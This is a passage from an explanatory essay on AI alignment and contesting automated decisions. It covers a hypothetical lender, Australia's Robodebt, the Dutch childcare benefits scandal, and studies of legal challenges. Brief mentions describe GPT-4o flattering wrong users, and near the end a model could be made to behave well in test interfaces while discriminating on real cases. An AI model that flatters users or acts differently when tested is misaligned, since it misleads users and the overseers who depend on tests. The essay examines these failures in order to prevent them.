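The conflict before the GPT-4o launch was informative for a similar reason. Users in the trial judged individual answers, while the expert testers had spent a long time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. Their unease was vague, but it pointed to a problem nobody had measured. OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days to test whether the model agreed with users who were plainly wrong. Instead the public found the problem, partly because flattery easily makes a funny or shocking post, according to Dai and colleagues. A fault that harms a few people undramatically gets no such publicity, so evaluators have more reason to follow up a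 vague warning about one.

Some disagreements will remain after everyone has the same facts. For example, the grid-world user reaches fewer goals when the assistant makes room for the bystander. If a system satisfies its users and passes expert review but draws well-founded objections from the people it affects, that suggests direct alignment without social alignment.

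## From a finding to its cause and a correction

Suppose the lender has checked the courier's complaint and agrees that the refusal was wrong. It still can't fix the problem until it knows the cause. The credit file may contain false data, the model may have misjudged accurate data, the lender may have given the model a bad rule, or a person who should have caught the mistake may have let it through.

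An investigator can usually tell these apart by reworking one case. Correcting the file and rerunning the same version of the model shows whether the data caused the refusal. If the model still rejects the application, a careful employee can apply the lender's written rules to the corrected file by hand. If the employee approves the loan, the model has misapplied the rules. If the employee also refuses, the refusal comes from the rules, and someone has to decide whether they are acceptable.

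Human review needs its own check because reviewers can miss any kind of error made earlier in the process. The investigator would want to know which documents the reviewer saw and whether they had the authority to change the result. The lender could also give reviewers some files with known errors, mixed in with their usual work, and count how many errors they catch.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Bearing on alignment |
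|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The decision changes when someone corrects the file and reruns the same model | Neither kind, for the model alone; social alignment, if the lender knows about the bad data and keeps using it |
| Model error | The model refuses an accurate file that the lender's rules would approve | Direct alignment, and social alignment if the error harms others |
| Rule or goal | The model and a careful employee reach the same harmful result from accurate data | Social alignment |
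| Failed human review | A reviewer had contrary evidence, or could have asked for it, and upheld the decision | Neither kind, for the model alone; both, for a system that includes its reviewers |

A wrong decision can have more than one cause. If a model rejects an otherwise perfect application because the file wrongly lists one small default from six years ago, correcting the file will reverse the decision, but the model may also give old defaults more weight than the lender intended. Running the model on applicants whose old defaults are genuine would show whether it does.

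So far, a refusal has counted as wrong only if it was wrong under the lender's own rules, so the 600 wrong refusals can't include any caused by a bad rule. Suppose the lender refuses everyone who has been self-employed for less than two years, and 15 of its 60 "mistaken" complaints come from people with good incomes whom that rule excludes. The appeals desk will correctly apply the rule and uphold all 15 refusals. An evaluator who then discards the complaints as mistaken loses the only evidence about the rule. The 15 complaints are a reason to check whether the rule is unfair, but they can't settle it, because that depends on how often such borrowers repay and how much a refusal harms them.

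### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, shows how much damage a bad rule can do when software follows it. The scheme relied on simple arithmetic. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined it, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a collection of extracts from the inquiry's report, explains how the scheme worked.

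People on benefits had declared their income every fortnight, while employers had told the tax office what they paid each person over a longer period, often a year. The system compared the two, and people were told to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period. It recorded a debt wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person received.

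Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Under simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 in a fortnight. The student earned nothing while on the benefit and so owes nothing. But averaging produces an income of

13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500

in every fortnight, so the system finds an overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 300) = A$100 in each of the 13. With the 10 percent penalty that the scheme added, the student's debt is A$1,430. The same calculation gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight.

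The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. The government's lawyers raised this in 2014, before the scheme began, and warnings continued after the launch. An internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

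| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal that reaches cabinet doesn't mention averaging and says the method of assessing income won't change |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service tells the minister that averaging produces false debts | Ministers defend the scheme and criticise those who complain |
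| January 2017 | A whistleblower in the benefits agency lists five errors in the system | The department calls the claims incorrect but introduces a manual check |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging can't prove a debt | The department neither appeals nor changes its method |
| 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates whether the scheme is legal | Officials give a false explanation of the 2014 legal advice |

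The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, almost three years after the council's letter.

### Why the warnings didn't stop it

The government already had enough complaints to see what was wrong. When a system applies one fixed rule to everyone, a single well-documented case can show that the rule gives false results, and the operator's records show how many people the rule has been applied to. By 27 January 2017, the department's figures showed that 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. Some of those debts were correct, but none had a sound basis without other evidence of what the person had earned.

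Some complaints concerned faults in the software. It sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name, and sometimes deleted income that people had declared. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* adds that, according to the whistleblower, staff could not check the system's results against evidence that people had already supplied. Robodebt therefore had model errors and failures of human review as well as a bad rule, but the rule would have produced the student's A$1,430 bill even if the software had worked perfectly.

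The tribunal's rulings corrected individual debts but left the method in place. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that from 2016 to 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. The department treated this disagreement as permission to continue. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Commission found that the 114 decisions accepting averaging, unlike the March 2017 ruling, had not considered the legal principles that might make it unlawful.

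The first tier heard cases in private and didn't publish its decisions, so someone fighting a debt in 2018 couldn't cite a decision that another person had won the year before. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which usually publishes its decisions. According to Kyrou, in May 2018 an official recommended against challenging one ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

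The manager of the department's appeals branch gave another explanation. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) quotes her as saying that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, although they had other work. But nobody had to read them all. If a clerk had recorded the main reason for each lost case, averaging would have appeared hundreds of times. The Commission recommended a system of this kind to bring significant rulings to senior officials' attention.

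The department also judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved, so a false debt improved both figures unless someone overturned it. Several people died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. Their deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but the Commission found that they didn't lead to a review of the method.

The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* puts the net cost to the government at A$565.2 million. The scheme was directly aligned only in the narrow sense that the software largely carried out its instructions, which didn't achieve what the government wanted.

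### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a model helped choose which families to investigate, and harsh rules determined what happened to them. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefit, according to *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews, 2024). The tax office treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Officials assumed parents were cheating if they made minor mistakes, such as sending documents late (DutchNews, 2023).

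Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 4 percent of each group have sent a document late. A model selects 20 percent of the first group for investigation and 5 percent of the second, without regard to who was late. Investigators then find 80 late families in the first group and 20 in the second, and demand that each of these families repay all the money. If the authority corrects the model so that it selects 12.5 percent of both groups, investigators will find 50 late families in each. The burden will then be equal, but 100 families will still have to repay everything because of a late document. Changing the penalty instead would help all 100 families but leave the first group facing four times as many investigations as the second.

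The two faults also need different evidence. One parent's letters from the tax office can show that the office demanded full repayment over a missing form, but an investigator needs selection rates for whole groups to show that the model selects foreign nationals more often. Both faults mainly concern social alignment, since the authority chose the risk factors and the penalties.

DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, penalties mounted and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though the figure doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal. In Australia the tribunal at least cancelled some of the debts, but NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report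 finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that the Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded the judiciary had offered no protection.

### When reports lead to change

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) analysed 168 legal cases from 19 countries about algorithmic decisions to find out what distinguishes successful challenges. Stewart recorded whether the claimants in each case had full, partial or no access to evidence about the system. Full access meant having the system's inputs, its outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases. A case counted as a success if it led to a judgment for the claimant, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

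| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms, which US law shields from much liability for what their users post. The one success without access came through politics, when California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment system after a public outcry.

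Detailed explanations made no visible difference. Among cases with access to evidence, 94 percent succeeded whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation or none. The four cases with a detailed explanation but no access all failed.

These figures don't prove that access helps claimants win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. The coding adds to the problem because Stewart classed borderline cases as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations, which people with strong cases can usually do. One person coded every case, although a second pass over 50 cases coded access the same way in 47. Seventeen cases without access are also unresolved. If all of them succeeded and all the ongoing cases with access failed, the gap in success rates would narrow to 64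 percent without access and 72 percent with it.

Stewart proposes letting people test the system that made a decision about them. The courier could resubmit the application without the disputed default. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. This would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. Each person would get up to 50 attempts, too few to map the whole model.

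An organisation can resist a complaint even when people have evidence. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) identifies six common responses across 43 disputes: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who may complain, defending the system's benefits, keeping information secret, and making small or slow concessions. For example, when Arkansas cut many disabled people's home care, officials pointed to recipients whose hours had gone up, although nearly half had lost a substantial number of hours.

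Some of these responses are claims about cause, which an investigator can check. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the decisions. Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" after a false facial-recognition match led to an accusation against a woman who was eight months pregnant. Pi and colleagues accept that blaming the human operator is sometimes fair. But the Detroit investigation began with a false match, so better detective work would have fixed only part of the problem.

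Disputes ended quickly when the harm was obvious, one institution was clearly responsible, and it had a cheap alternative. Britain abandoned its algorithm for school exam grades within the year because it could use teachers' assessments instead. In Idaho, the state claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret. The claimants secured an agreement in 2017 to replace the formula, but the state hadn't fully carried it out by 2026. Robodebt also had an alternative, since staff used to review the 20,000 or so most suspicious files by hand each year, but going back to that would have given up most of the promised savings.

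The 43 disputes all attracted publicity, so they can't show how often complaints succeed in general. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often publicised harms lead to more than a statement. The paper uses a language model to classify what followed 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI harms.

| What followed | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
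| A public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| An investigation | 34% |
| A change to the AI's design or development | 11% |
| A change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

The language model agreed with human coders on 87 percent of actions, so the smaller percentages are especially uncertain. Companies may also have fixed faults without telling anyone. But people affected by a system they didn't use were almost absent from the record. They took legal action in 2.6 percent of incidents and joined a public outcry in 0.6 percent. Xiao and colleagues found that these people played no part in compensation, redesign or policy changes.

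### What to do with a finding

A finding can make it profitable to look for more mistakes of the same kind. The lender would lose $120,000 by checking all 3,000 refusals. But suppose it knows that a common cause of wrong refusals is a stranger's default on the applicant's credit record. It searches for mismatched names and finds 500 refusals, 350 of them wrong. Checking all 500 costs $50,000 and recovers loans worth $105,000. The credit bureau also has to fix how it matches names, or the lender will have to repeat the search every month.

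If wrong refusals increase sharply after an update, the quickest response is to restore the previous version of the model and investigate afterwards. This helps only if the previous version didn't have the fault, and it may bring back problems the update had solved.

Retraining makes sense when the model has misjudged accurate data. Xiao and colleagues mention that LinkedIn revised a name-prediction algorithm using a more diverse set of names to reduce gender bias. The lender can't rely on its archive of past loans for new data, because it leaves out refused applicants. The ten model errors found through complaints are too few to learn much from, and they come only from people who complain. A random sample of refusals would supply more examples, and more typical ones.

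The lender can also turn its 90 complaints into test cases for every future version of the model. The model should approve the 30 applicants whom the lender wrongly refused, with their files corrected where necessary, and still refuse the other 60. Without those 60, a model that approved everybody would pass every test. The lender should keep the test cases out of the training data, because otherwise the model could pass by memorising them. If another firm built the model, that firm needs the cases too.

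None of this fixes a bad rule. A model retrained to follow the two-year rule for self-employed people more exactly would refuse them more consistently. The lender has to change the rule and then decide whether to reopen old cases. According to a document on Right to Know, a site for freedom-of-information requests, the Ombudsman in a separate Australian dispute over how officials had apportioned income asked the benefits agency to check a statistically significant sample of past debts. The sample also had to include underpayments, which people are less likely to notice, and cases the agency had referred to prosecutors.

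### How to halve complaints without fixing anything

A lender that takes complaints seriously may tell a manager to reduce them. Suppose the manager has to cut complaints from the usual 90 to 45. Approving all 600 wrongly refused applicants would remove only 30 complaints, so the manager would miss the target even after fixing every mistake. Removing the complaints form link from the refusal email might halve the share who complain among both rightly and wrongly refused applicants. That would bring complaints down to 45 at no cost, but all 600 people would still be wrongly refused.

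An organisation can reduce complaints without fixing their cause, even if nobody intends this. The officials who designed Robodebt left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters because they wanted people to respond online and save the department money. This made a false debt harder to dispute. The CFPB's new identity checks could also reduce its complaint totals whether or not companies treat people any better. An organisation can also settle with its most persistent complainants. Arkansas, for example, made exceptions for individual claimants while resisting an audit of the whole system.

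The best safeguard is to judge the manager by how many refusals in a random sample are wrong, instead of by the number of complaints. If 60 of 300 sampled refusals are wrong before the link disappears, about 60 in a new sample of 300 will still be wrong afterwards. Someone outside the manager's department should draw the sample and check the cases against outside documents, because otherwise the manager could improve the figures by choosing lenient reviewers.

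The lender can use the same phone survey to find out whether complaining has become harder, by asking all 300 people whether they know how to complain. A fall from 50 to 25 percent would be clear, whereas only about three of the 60 wrongly refused people will have complained, which is too few to reveal a trend. Test calls, like the ones New York's auditors made, would show whether the helpline works.

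If people can test systems themselves, organisations will have an incentive to cheat on those tests. Stewart warns that a company could make its model behave well in the test interface but still discriminate on real applications, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Regulators could run unannounced tests with unusual changes to the inputs, and require logs that show whether the model treats test cases differently.

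Robodebt's lesson for public bodies is that somebody outside the department must be able to see the pattern. The Commission recommended that independent experts have access to the rules behind automated decisions, and that a body be set up to audit such systems. Under the law that Kyrou describes, Australia's replacement tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. The tribunal can also compel a department to attend a hearing.

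Kyrou thinks these powers would have forced a ruling on the issue by March 2017, but acknowledges that the department could have avoided one by offering to settle. The tribunal could make that tactic less useful by publishing how many cases each department settles and what they were about. A long run of abandoned debts, all based on averaging, would then be visible even if no case reached a decision.
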